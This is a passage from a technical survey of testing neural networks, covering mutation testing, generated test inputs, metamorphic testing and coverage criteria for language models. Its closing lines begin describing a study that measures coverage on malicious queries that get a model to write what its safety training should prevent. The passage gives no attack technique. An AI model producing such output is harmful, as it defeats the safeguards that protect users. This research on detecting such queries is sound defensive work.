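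DeepCrime scores a test suite by comparing the mutants it kills with those the training data kills. Suppose the training data kills every mutant with noise in at least 30% of its training pictures, but the test suite kills only those with noise in at least 50%. The training data kills mutants across a range of 70 percentage points (30% to 100%) and the suite across 50, so the suite scores 50/70, or about 0.71.

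### Does changing the training data change the program?

Panichella and Liem doubt that some of this is mutation testing. They compare training a network to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until enough of them pass. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the labelled training pictures are the tests. Changing a training label therefore changes a test, but mutation testing is supposed to change the program, not the tests.

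The comparison is apt, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a tester who wants to judge the held-out pictures. Panichella and Liem themselves describe two test suites, the training data and the held-out data. Changing labels in the training data produces a different network but leaves the held-out data unchanged. Developers interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues also said that wrong labels are a common real fault. The objection applies more strongly to DeepCrime's mutation score, because DeepCrime plants faults in the training data and also uses that data as a test suite to determine which mutants count.

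In their view, only post-training operators clearly change the program. But these operators are unrealistic because the training algorithm acts as the programmer, and it follows strict rules and will never copy a layer or swap two neurons.

Their objection to the two assumptions is harder to answer. A correct ordinary program passes all its tests, so "close to correct" has a clear meaning. A network that gets every training picture right has probably memorised some of them, and one that gets every held-out picture right may still fail in use, so nobody can say how far a network is from the correct one. It is also unclear what counts as a simple fault. Repeating the same training on the same data changes nearly every weight, even though it isn't a mutation. Silencing one neuron may have a large effect or none.

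There is no good reason to assume that mutants of a network resemble real faults. But mutants of ordinary code are useful even though they reproduce few real mistakes exactly, because tests that kill them also catch real faults. Researchers can measure whether the same is true for networks.

### Comparing mutants with real faults

Ahmed and colleagues took 86 real faults from four public collections, 19 in training data and 67 in training code. For each fault, they trained the faulty and repaired versions five times each. They then used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants of the repaired version and checked whether the mutants failed on the same inputs as the faulty version.

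An input kills a trained copy of a faulty network if that copy gets the input wrong and the matching repaired copy gets it right. The killing probability of an input is the share of the five faulty copies it kills. Here are invented values for four pictures.

| Picture | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred seven | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Faint four | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
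| Slanted nine | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

If $K_M(t)$ and $K_F(t)$ are the killing probabilities of input $t$ for the mutant and the real fault, then the two measures are

$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(K_M(t), K_F(t))}$$

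Coupling strength is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, so most of what kills this mutant also reveals the real fault. Overlap is only 1.0/2.8, or 0.36, because the slanted nine and the open zero reveal the fault but don't kill the mutant.

Coupling strength can be misleadingly high. If only the barred seven killed the mutant, and only in one of the five copies, the mutant would hardly differ from a healthy network. Coupling would still be a perfect 1 (0.2/0.2), while overlap would be 0.08. Coupling is also 1 for every mutant if the real fault is so severe that the network gets everything wrong.

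Ahmed and colleagues ran DeepMutation++ both with its default settings and with settings that ranged from mild to extreme. For each fault, they recorded which of the three approaches had the highest median score.

| Measure | DeepCrime (pre-training) | DeepMutation++, default | DeepMutation++, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling strength | 56 faults | 9 faults | 21 faults |
| Overlap | 64 faults | 1 fault | 21 faults |

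Ties went to DeepCrime because it more often produced a few mutants very close to the real fault. That is a weak reason, since DeepCrime also made many more mutants and so had more chances to make a close one. Its median was 153 per fault, against 30 and 16 for the two versions of DeepMutation++. The win counts may therefore overstate DeepCrime's advantage. But a statistical test on the median scores, which doesn't use the tie rule, also found a significant advantage for DeepCrime on both measures and against both versions of DeepMutation++.

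The advantage also held across individual operators. DeepCrime's best operators had a median coupling strength of about 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for the best in DeepMutation++, which silences neurons. Operators that add, copy or remove layers did worst. Overlap was much lower, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and below 0.20 for all the others. So pre-training mutants are more realistic than post-training ones, but most pre-training mutants still fail on rather different inputs from the real fault.

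One of the top three operators for coupling strength also raises doubts about that measure. It removes the validation set, the pictures developers use to monitor training. *TensorMutation* reports that this change left the trained weights exactly the same in 13 of the 17 programs to which it applied. Some of the operator's high coupling may therefore come from ordinary differences between training runs. Those differences mostly affect pictures that are hard for any network, which a real fault is likely to affect too.

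Neither tool imitated faults in training data well. For the 19 data faults, overlap stayed below 0.4 for every approach. Ahmed and colleagues call for better operators for problems such as missing values and duplicates. For another seven faults, both measures were close to zero, usually because the task was so easy that nearly all the networks got everything right. In one of these cases, which had only twenty training examples, every pre-training mutant reached perfect accuracy, while the network with the real fault stayed at about 60%.

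### What testers give up for speed

The more realistic mutants take much longer to make. Kim and colleagues measured the average time to make one mutant for each of four tasks.

| Task | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | 13 seconds | 204 seconds | 1,212 seconds |
| Recognising speakers | 19 seconds | 255 seconds | 18,549 seconds |
| Following a person's gaze | 14 seconds | 170 seconds | 22,445 seconds |
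| Steering a car | 44 seconds | 726 seconds | 39,976 seconds |

MuFF was about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime on average, but only 6 times as fast on digits, where training is quick. It took about 15 times as long as DeepMutation++ because it makes enough copies of each mutant to get a stable accuracy figure and searches for the right strength of change.

For that extra time, MuFF makes mutants that are better at telling test suites apart. Kim and colleagues compared the mutation scores of a full test suite and a weak one, from which they had removed the inputs that the network was unsure about. They define sensitivity as the relative drop in the score:

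$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score of full suite} - \text{score of weak suite}}{\text{score of full suite}}$$

On digits, average sensitivity was 100% for MuFF, 85% for DeepCrime and 20% for DeepMutation++. Across all four tasks, MuFF scored 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime. A high score for MuFF is expected, because it searches for mutants that are hard to kill and the weak test suite lacks the unclear inputs that kill them.

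However, a method's sensitivity doesn't make its artificial faults realistic. The activation patterns of MuFF's mutants were closer to one another than to those of DeepCrime's mutants. Kim and colleagues present this as a sign that MuFF's mutants are a distinct kind, but it may equally be a sign that they are further from real faults. Ahmed and colleagues left MuFF out of their comparison because it has only two operators and hadn't been peer reviewed, so there is no figure for its coupling with real faults.

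Mutants made by changing a network's weights directly are also hard to link to a particular mistake. If a test suite can't kill a mutant with 5% of its weights slightly weakened, it's not clear what tests to add. A mutant that DeepCrime made by mislabelling sevens in the training data is more informative, because if the suite can't kill it, the tester learns that the suite could miss that mistake and can add more sevens.

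TensorMutation is designed to produce realistic faults quickly. It uses a neural network, trained on 25,252 pairs of original and mutated networks made with DeepCrime, to predict how each kind of mistake changes the weights. It can then apply the predicted change to a new network without retraining it. The evaluation compared the results with 12 real faults in small classifiers and included, as a control, random changes of the same size as the predicted ones.

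| Kind of mutant | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of matching size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between TensorMutation and DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. With only 12 faults, the other differences could be due to chance, and two of the 12 had such poor test data that every method scored zero. Even so, random changes of a suitable size overlapped with real faults about as well as DeepCrime's mutants, which were modelled on developers' mistakes.

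This is partly because the faults differ in severity. Overlap cannot exceed the smaller total of kills divided by the larger. In the invented example, the totals are 1.2 and 2.6, so the limit is 0.46 however well the mutant imitates the fault. Four of the real faults caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many kills as DeepCrime's mutants. DeepCrime is designed to find mild mutants because they challenge a test suite, whereas developers probably notice and report severe faults. A mutant that exposes a weak suite well may therefore look unrealistic on this measure, and TensorMutation's designers suggest that exposing weak suites and imitating real faults may need different tools.

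### Predicting how many faults a suite will detect

Mutants don't have to resemble real faults to predict how many faults a test suite will detect. TEASMA makes this prediction with DeepMutation++ mutants, which take little compute to create. It counts each group of similar misclassified images as one fault, using the clustering method from the earlier study of test variety.

1. Run the training pictures through the network and sort the misread ones into groups.
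2. Draw hundreds of random subsets of the training pictures, of many different sizes. For each subset, record its mutation score and the share of groups from which it has at least one picture.
3. Fit a curve that predicts this share from the mutation score.
4. Calculate the mutation score of a new test suite and read the prediction off the curve.

The aim is to find out whether a test suite is good enough before paying people to label it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried the method on eight combinations of network and image dataset, including ImageNet. The typical error was 9 percentage points with mutation scores, 17 with distance-based surprise coverage and 18 with input distribution coverage. Making mutants by retraining would have been impractical. On one small digit classifier, the mutation analysis took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains the network for each mutant,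 and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which doesn't.

The curve was far from a straight line for most of the networks, and its shape varied widely. A mutation score of 80% could therefore mean quite different things for two digit classifiers, and a developer who retrains a network has to refit the curve. This is a good reason not to treat a raw mutation score as a measure of test adequacy.

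Suite size may explain much of the predictions' accuracy, because larger suites both kill more mutants and contain pictures from more groups. The predictions should therefore be compared with ones based on the number of pictures alone, which might be almost as accurate. Surprise coverage and input distribution coverage also rise with suite size but predicted less accurately, which suggests that the mutants add some information beyond suite size.

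TEASMA also relies on the new pictures resembling the training pictures, so it has the same weakness as input distribution coverage. A suite can get an excellent predicted score without including any handwriting styles that the training set lacks.

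## Are generated test inputs valid, and are the right answers known?

Collecting and labelling new handwriting is slow, so many testing tools generate their own pictures. If a network seems to misread a generated picture, that counts as a failure only if the picture shows a digit and the tester knows which one. Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) that existing tools were built on the assumption that both conditions hold.

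### How tools generate inputs

DeepXplore starts from a picture that several networks classify the same way and alters it until one of them disagrees. Suppose they all read the picture as the digit $c$. The tool picks one network, $F_j$, and one inactive neuron, $n$, at random, then changes the picture $x$ in small steps to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \; - \; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \; + \; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

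Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. The first term keeps the other networks on the original answer, the second pushes $F_j$ away from it, and the third raises neuron coverage. For digit images, Pei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1.

For example, suppose three networks each give "7" a probability of 0.9. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the tool darkens the picture until $F_j$ gives "7" a probability of 0.2 and the other two give it 0.8, the objective rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and $F_j$ probably classifies the picture as another digit.

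Unlimited changes could turn a picture into noise, so Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: lightening or darkening the whole picture, altering one small rectangle, and adding many tiny dark patches. From 2,000 starting pictures, their tool found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three digit classifiers.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the fuzzers that testers use on ordinary programs. Their tool doesn't need gradients. It repeats these steps:

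1. Pick a picture from a collection, favouring recent additions.
2. Add random noise, if necessary with a limit on how far any pixel can move from the original.
3. Run the network and find the most similar activations seen so far.
4. If even those are further away than a set distance, add the picture to the collection.
5. If the output meets a condition that the tester is looking for, report the picture.

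For text, the second step deletes, adds or replaces a character.

DeepTest alters images to mimic conditions that a car's camera might encounter. It adjusts their brightness and contrast, blurs them, adds fog or rain, and shifts, scales, slants or rotates them.

Other tools use a generative model, which learns from the training data to produce new, similar pictures. Sinvad uses such a model to compress a picture into a short list of numbers, changes one number at random, and turns the list back into a picture. A tool called Feature Perturbations alters values in the early layers of a generative model. DeepJanus uses no generative model and instead converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control the lines, and draws the digit again.

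### Can anyone still read the picture?

In 2021, Dola and colleagues checked whether three tools generated valid pictures for testing four digit classifiers and four networks that read house numbers. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same pictures as the networks. The autoencoder estimates the probability $p(x)$ that it would reproduce a generated picture $x$. This probability is high for pictures like the training data. They counted $x$ as valid if $p(x)$ reached a threshold. For digits, they chose the threshold that best separated MNIST from a collection of clothing pictures of the same size.

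By this test, 42% of the generated pictures were invalid on average, rising to between 73% and 100% in the worst cases. The rate depended heavily on the kind of change. When DeepXplore altered one rectangle, more than 90% of its digits failed the test on all four classifiers, but fewer than 1% failed when it added small patches.

Dola and colleagues then added $p(x)$ to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search looked for pictures that were both misclassified and likely. From the same starting pictures, the new search produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check the results. The experiment therefore shows that a search can satisfy the filter, which is useful only if the filter's results match human judgments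 of validity.

Riccio and Tonella had people judge pictures produced by five test generators. Each generator produced 100 MNIST digits and 100 house numbers, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet photographs. The generators always started from a 5 or, for the photographs, from a picture of a pizza. Two people looked at each generated picture and said what it showed, or that it showed nothing of the right kind. In total, 220 people took part.

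The filter designed by Dola and colleagues did very badly on DeepXplore's digits. The two assessors agreed on 93 of the 100 pictures, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. The filter accepted all 18 invalid pictures and rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones. MNIST digits have a pure black background, so even faint noise makes a picture unlike anything in the training set, although a person can still read it. The 42% figure therefore probably overstates the share of generated pictures that are unreadable.

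A second filter, SelfOracle, uses only how badly an autoencoder reproduces a picture, and its verdicts matched people's more often. Agreement averaged 78% across both filters and all three collections. On photographs, the filters accepted every generated picture, including some from Sinvad that people said showed no real object. Those pictures were jumbles of realistic textures, and an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can reproduce almost any texture.

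Both filters measure how much a picture resembles the training data, so they may reject readable handwriting in an unfamiliar style, as may the filter in input distribution coverage. A picture can also be readable but unrealistic. For example, a digit covered in coloured specks would be valid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, but a cheque reader might never receive one.

### The label may not survive

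A readable picture can still be a bad test if its label is wrong. Generators usually give a new picture the label of the one it was made from. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network answers "1", the tool reports a failure even though the network is right. The table shows how people judged the pictures in Riccio and Tonella's study, all of which the tools had reported as failures.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Valid digits that kept their label | House numbers: valid | Valid house numbers that kept their label |
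|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz (faint noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

People could nearly always read the house numbers that Sinvad produced, but only 9% of them were still fives. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. The tools therefore misreported most of the "failures" on house numbers.

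These figures may be too high or too low. Riccio and Tonella left out pictures on which the two assessors disagreed, including about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. Those were probably the least clear pictures, so the tools may look better than they are. But house-number photographs are small and blurry, and people may misread some of them even when unaltered, which could explain part of the loss of labels. All the digits also started as fives, and other digits might change more or less easily.

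Faint noise usually leaves a clear digit readable and its label correct, but it can't turn a plain seven into one with a bar. Generative models can make larger changes, so they can produce handwriting that nobody has tested before, but they can also produce a different digit, which makes the label wrong. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two approaches by generating new pictures, checking them, and then making small changes to the ones that pass. People would still have to label the new starting pictures.

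### Using another network as the oracle

Some outputs are wrong whatever the picture shows. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a badly written loss function. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no MNIST picture caused a numerical error, but their fuzzer quickly found pictures for which the result was "not a number". This is equivalent to a crash, and it is a fault even if the picture is random noise. When a classifier simply misreads a digit, however, the output alone doesn't show the error.

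DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its test oracle. If a picture has one right answer and two networks give different ones, at least one network is wrong. The tester can therefore detect an error without labeling the picture, but can't tell which network made it. When Pei and colleagues retrained networks on these pictures, they used the majority answer as the label, which is incorrect whenever the minority is right. If a picture is unreadable, disagreement doesn't show an error.

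Agreement between networks is even less informative than disagreement. Three classifiers trained on the same MNIST handwriting may all misread a barred seven in the same way, and the tool will report nothing. Very similar networks also rarely disagree. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with a version whose training set differed by one picture, and the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 pictures, the search took 257 steps on average to find one.

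Disagreement between networks is much more useful when one of them is a trusted reference. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines in the training set as ones and trained a second LeNet-5 on the result. They generated pictures that the original network classified as 9 and the second classified as 1, then looked for the most similar pictures in the training set. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. It is a rare case of tracing failures back to the fault that caused them. However, the method depended on a network trained on clean labels, and a developer with clean labels would not need to look for the wrong ones.

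A more practical case is a quantised network, a copy that stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The copy should give the same answers as the original, so testers can check it against the original. Odena and Goodfellow used their fuzzer to find inputs on which the two networks' answers differ.

### Rotating a digit

Metamorphic testing is the ordinary software-testing method most likely to carry over to neural networks. Its inventors meant it for programs whose outputs are hard to check, and a digit classifier reading new handwriting is such a program. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on neurons being like lines of code.

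A metamorphic relation has two parts, one about the inputs and one about the outputs:

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(h(x_1), h(x_2)\big)$$

For the digit classifier $h$, $R_i$ could be "$x_2$ is $x_1$ rotated by five degrees" and $R_o$ could be "the answers are the same". If the network classifies a picture as 7 and the rotated copy as 1, at least one answer must be wrong. If it classifies both as 1, the test passes even if the picture shows a 7, because the test only detects a mistake when the rotation changes the answer.

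At 180 degrees, the same relation breaks down for most digits.

| Original | Rotation | Right answer for the rotated picture | What "the answers are the same" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5° | 6 | Works |
| 8 | 180° | 8 | Works |
| 6 | 180° | 9 | Reports a failure when the network is right |
| 4 | 180° | None | Tests the network on a picture that isn't a digit |

If the test expects digits to keep their labels when turned upside down, then with 1,000 pictures of each digit, a perfect network would trigger about 2,000 false alarms on the sixes and nines alone. A network that wrongly read an upside-down 6 as a 6 would pass. The tester could write a better relation for 180 degrees, in which 6 becomes 9, 9 becomes 6, 0 and 8 stay the same, and the other digits are left out. Angles in between are harder because a neat 7 may still look like a 7 after a rotation of 30 degrees while a slanted 7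 starts to look like a 1, and no formula gives the limit for a particular picture.

*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* describes the usual rule for ordinary programs, which is that any violation of a metamorphic relation means the program has a bug. This rule works when the relation is exact. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for $x$ and $-x$ (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). For a neural network that reads digits, the relation "a slightly rotated seven is still a seven" is only usually true, so a violation may come from an input where the relation doesn't hold rather than from a bug in the network.

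The label figures in the table of generators also give false-alarm rates. Those tools rely on the relation "a small change keeps the label", so the false-alarm rate is the share of valid pictures that no longer matched their original label. This was 1% for DLFuzz on digits and 91% for Sinvad on house numbers.

*DeepTest* had to deal with inexact relations too, because several steering angles can be safe for the same stretch of road. It accepts the network's angle $\theta_t$ for an altered picture if

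$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the human driver's angle for the original picture and MSE is the network's average squared error on unaltered pictures. Because it uses the driver's angle, this version isn't free of labels; it reuses one label for many altered pictures. The number of reported failures depends heavily on $\lambda$. For simple changes such as blurring and shifting, it was 23,391 at $\lambda$ = 1, 330 at $\lambda$ = 5 and 3 at $\lambda$ = 10.

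Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees may change the right steering angle, just as a large rotation can turn one digit into another. DeepTest therefore leaves out any simple image change that raises the network's average error by more than a set amount. This removes changes that alter the right answer, but it could also hide a real weakness. If a network steered badly on all slightly tilted pictures, the tool would drop tilting from the tests.

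With $\lambda$ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures on three driving networks. Its developers looked through them and found 130 false alarms (about 2%). That rate is very low, but they were judging their own tool and described the check as subjective. Also, 4,112 of the reports came from one network in fog, so the large total may reflect only a few distinct faults.

### Metamorphic testing of other classifiers

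Metamorphic testing of machine learning is older than these tools. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) cites a 2011 overview by Xie and co-workers. Some simpler classifiers have relations that must hold exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, so shuffling the training pictures must not change its answers, except where there are ties. If shuffling does change other answers, the code has a bug. The same relation doesn't hold for a neural network, because retraining changes its answers even without shuffling.

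Relations for a trained network therefore mostly come from knowledge of the subject, and they can reveal problems that accuracy doesn't show. *From Principles to Practice* describes a 2026 test of a network that classifies farmland in satellite images. One relation required the output to change in a consistent direction as a measure of vegetation increased. The network violated it in 47.2% of 5,000 cases, although its overall accuracy was strong. The developers then retrained the network for two other relations and added a rule that corrects its output for this one. The average violation rate over four relations fell from 24.1% to 3.8%. A rule that forces the output to obey a relation removes the violations, but the corrected answers can still be wrong.

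### Language models

For text, a test can change the input by paraphrasing a question. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4 and two open models, all three much weaker than current models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two things in a text are related. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

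The researchers then checked more than 900 violations by hand, taking up to three from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real failures and 38% to be false alarms. Earlier studies had reported false-alarm rates of 0% to 57% for other language software. Because every combination had equal weight, 62% is the rate for a typical relation, not the share of real failures a tester would find among all the violations.

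The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. In one case, the tool was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people would recognise. Repeating the test doesn't help identify these false alarms. When Cho and colleagues ran each test that had shown a violation ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad inputs appeared every time, compared with 28% of all violations.

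Other false alarms came from the automatic judge. Comparing sentences is harder than comparing a digit classifier's answers, because two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the judge scored two answers as different when both meant "unknown". In the task about relations, a model might call one king another's son and then his successor, and both answers would be right. The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another produced no such errors, because the model had to choose from three fixed answers.

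The study also compared the relations with human labels for the original inputs.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong, and the relations flagged only roughly a quarter of those (10 of the 37 percentage points). Each test used only one relation, so a tester could catch more by applying many relations to each input. The paper presents the 11% in the lower left as failures that labelled data misses, but that figure is a share of all tests and includes false alarms.

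Terragni, who co-wrote that study, recommends choosing five to ten relations for a particular product and tracking how often each new version violates them. This is a sensible use of an imperfect oracle because, if the inputs stay the same, bad paraphrases will affect the old and new versions alike, so a sudden rise in violations is still informative. The method requires several runs because the models' answers vary. More than a third of the violations appeared in half or fewer of the ten runs. This inconsistency seems a bigger problem than the study suggests.

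Mathematics problems avoid much of this trouble, because two numbers are easy to compare. Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, tested five small models on school and competition problems. One edit added a sentence saying that all quantities were exactly as given, which can't change the right answer. After this edit, the models changed 71.8% of their wrong answers and 8.9% of their right ones. Since 69.5% of the original answers were right, about 78% of the changes replaced a wrong answer. The other changes also revealed an error, because the original answer was right and the new one therefore had to be wrong.

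A second kind of edit was meant to change the right answer, for example by doubling a quantity or replacing "more" with "less". It was almost useless for telling wrong answers from right ones, because the models kept their old answer for 11.4% of the problems they had got wrong and 10.3% of those they had got right. Some of these edits may not have changed the right answer, since doubling a number that the solution doesn't use has no effect on it, and nobody checked the edited problems one by one. Jung and Chang could tell which kind of edit was useful only because they had the correct answers to the original problems.

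## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify pictures or steer cars. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, generates text. The few studies of coverage in language models have found much the same as the studies on pictures. Coverage gives some indication of how varied a test suite is, but very little indication of how many errors it reveals.

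### What is different about a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a question $x$, the probability of an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is therefore

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

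An answer of 50 tokens takes 50 runs of the network, and each run depends on the tokens picked before it. Many products pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

Suppose the bank with the cheque reader also has an assistant that answers customers' questions. If a customer asks whether a cheque has cleared, "Yes, on Tuesday" and "It cleared on 3 March" may both be right, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge the answer, as in metamorphic testing of language models.

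Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which updates a token's numbers with information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works much like the digit classifier's layers but handles each token separately. A neuron therefore has one activation for every token rather than one for the whole input, and coverage depends on how the tester reduces these activations to a single value, as well as on the threshold. Suppose a neuron's activations for a four-token question are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the question covers the neuron if the tester uses the highest value (0.9), but not the average (0.3) or the value at the last token (0).

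Model size is the other obstacle. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out which criteria were practical to run on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters (weights and biases). They kept neuron coverage, the two top-k criteria, TensorFuzz's criterion and a version of Neural Coverage that doesn't use the training data.

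They ruled out DeepGauge's other three criteria, which require the range of every neuron over the whole training set. They also ruled out surprise coverage, which requires the activations themselves. Storing the activations for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They excluded path coverage and causal coverage as too complex for large models. Causal coverage takes hundreds of times as long to run as neuron coverage.

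### New inputs or errors?

When adversarial inputs raise coverage, they may do so because they cause errors or simply because they are new. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. Their main results cover three models: BERT (110 million parameters), which is mostly used to classify text; Llama-2 (7 billion), which writes text; and T5 (220 million), which turns one text into another.

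They trained the models further on four classification tasks: sorting news stories by topic, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, recognising questions that mean the same, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also used two writing tasks, translation and summarising. To measure coverage, they averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text. They tested seven criteria, two of them at three settings each, for a total of 11 versions and 33 combinations with the three models.

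For the classification tasks, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They made a noisy set of the same size by changing letters or words without changing the model's answer, for example by misspelling "How" as "Htow". They also made an adversarial set with the same kinds of change, chosen so that the model misclassified each text. Then they added either the noisy or the adversarial set to the original texts and measured coverage again. The table shows the rise in coverage, in percentage points, for models like Llama-2.

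| Criterion | Noisy texts added | Adversarial texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.25) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

At the low threshold, neuron coverage had almost no room to rise. The original texts alone covered 97% of the neurons in Llama-2, 99% in T5 and 100% in BERT.

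Across all 33 combinations, adversarial texts raised coverage only about 0.3 percentage points more than noisy texts did. The paper gives this figure as 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in others, and the entries in its results table average about 0.23. In that table, noisy texts raised coverage by an average of 4.6 points and adversarial texts by 4.8. So about 95% of the apparent sensitivity to errors is sensitivity to new text.

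Some gaps were larger than the average. At a threshold of 0.75, adversarial texts added more than twice as much neuron coverage as noisy ones on models like Llama-2, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations. But an attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, so the adversarial texts may simply be more heavily altered than the noisy ones. All the errors came from attacks, so the experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as taking a sarcastic film review for praise.

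Ren and colleagues ran three of the criteria that Zhou and colleagues had ruled out as requiring too much computation. This is possible if a smaller collection of texts stands in for the full training data, but the range recorded for each neuron may then be too narrow. The 5,000 original texts pushed between 45% and 50% of neurons above their recorded maximum, compared with 13.5% for 10,000 ordinary digits on LeNet-4. If about half the neurons leave their recorded range on ordinary text, that range doesn't describe their normal behavior well.

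### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage did better at recognising varied test suites. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two repetitive sets, one of 5,000 texts and one larger, both made by repeatedly altering a small sample of the originals slightly. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller repetitive set lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations for classification and 18 of 22 for the writing tasks.

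The more important half of that prediction is that a varied set should score higher than a larger repetitive one. This held in 30 of the 33 classification results, which is rather surprising because the older criteria mostly failed the similar test on pictures that Yuan and colleagues used to argue for Neural Coverage. Perhaps averaging over all the tokens in a text reduces the effect of one altered word.

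Neural Coverage, which did best in that comparison on images, ranked all the sets correctly in only three of six cases here, counting both the plain version and the version that depends on the order of the tests. Most of its mistakes were in ranking the two repetitive sets.

A second experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. But as with digits, the labels would already show that a class is missing, and the questions the bank's assistant receives have no such labels.

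Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. They started with 1,000 texts and counted how many of 10,000 altered texts changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Altered texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
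| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%. That is an increase of over a quarter, which looks like a decent result for coverage. The gain is 4.56 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives it as 3.35, which matches none of its tables.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair. The guided fuzzer puts texts that raise coverage back in the queue and alters them again, while the random version alters only the original texts. The guided texts can therefore accumulate more changes, which makes a different answer more likely even if coverage is a poor guide. Using all three criteria puts the most texts back in the queue, so it would gain the most from these extra changes. A fairer baseline would put texts back at random, at the same rate. Some of the changed answers may also be correct,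 since a change of tense can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

The results were similar for all three models, and Ren and colleagues conclude that size made little difference between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and outside researchers can't measure neuron coverage on most of them because their developers don't publish the weights.

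### Detecting malicious queries

Zhou and colleagues studied a narrower kind of failure, in which a malicious query gets a model to write something its safety training should prevent. They measured coverage at the last token of the query, before the model had written anything. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries, then added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 malicious queries.

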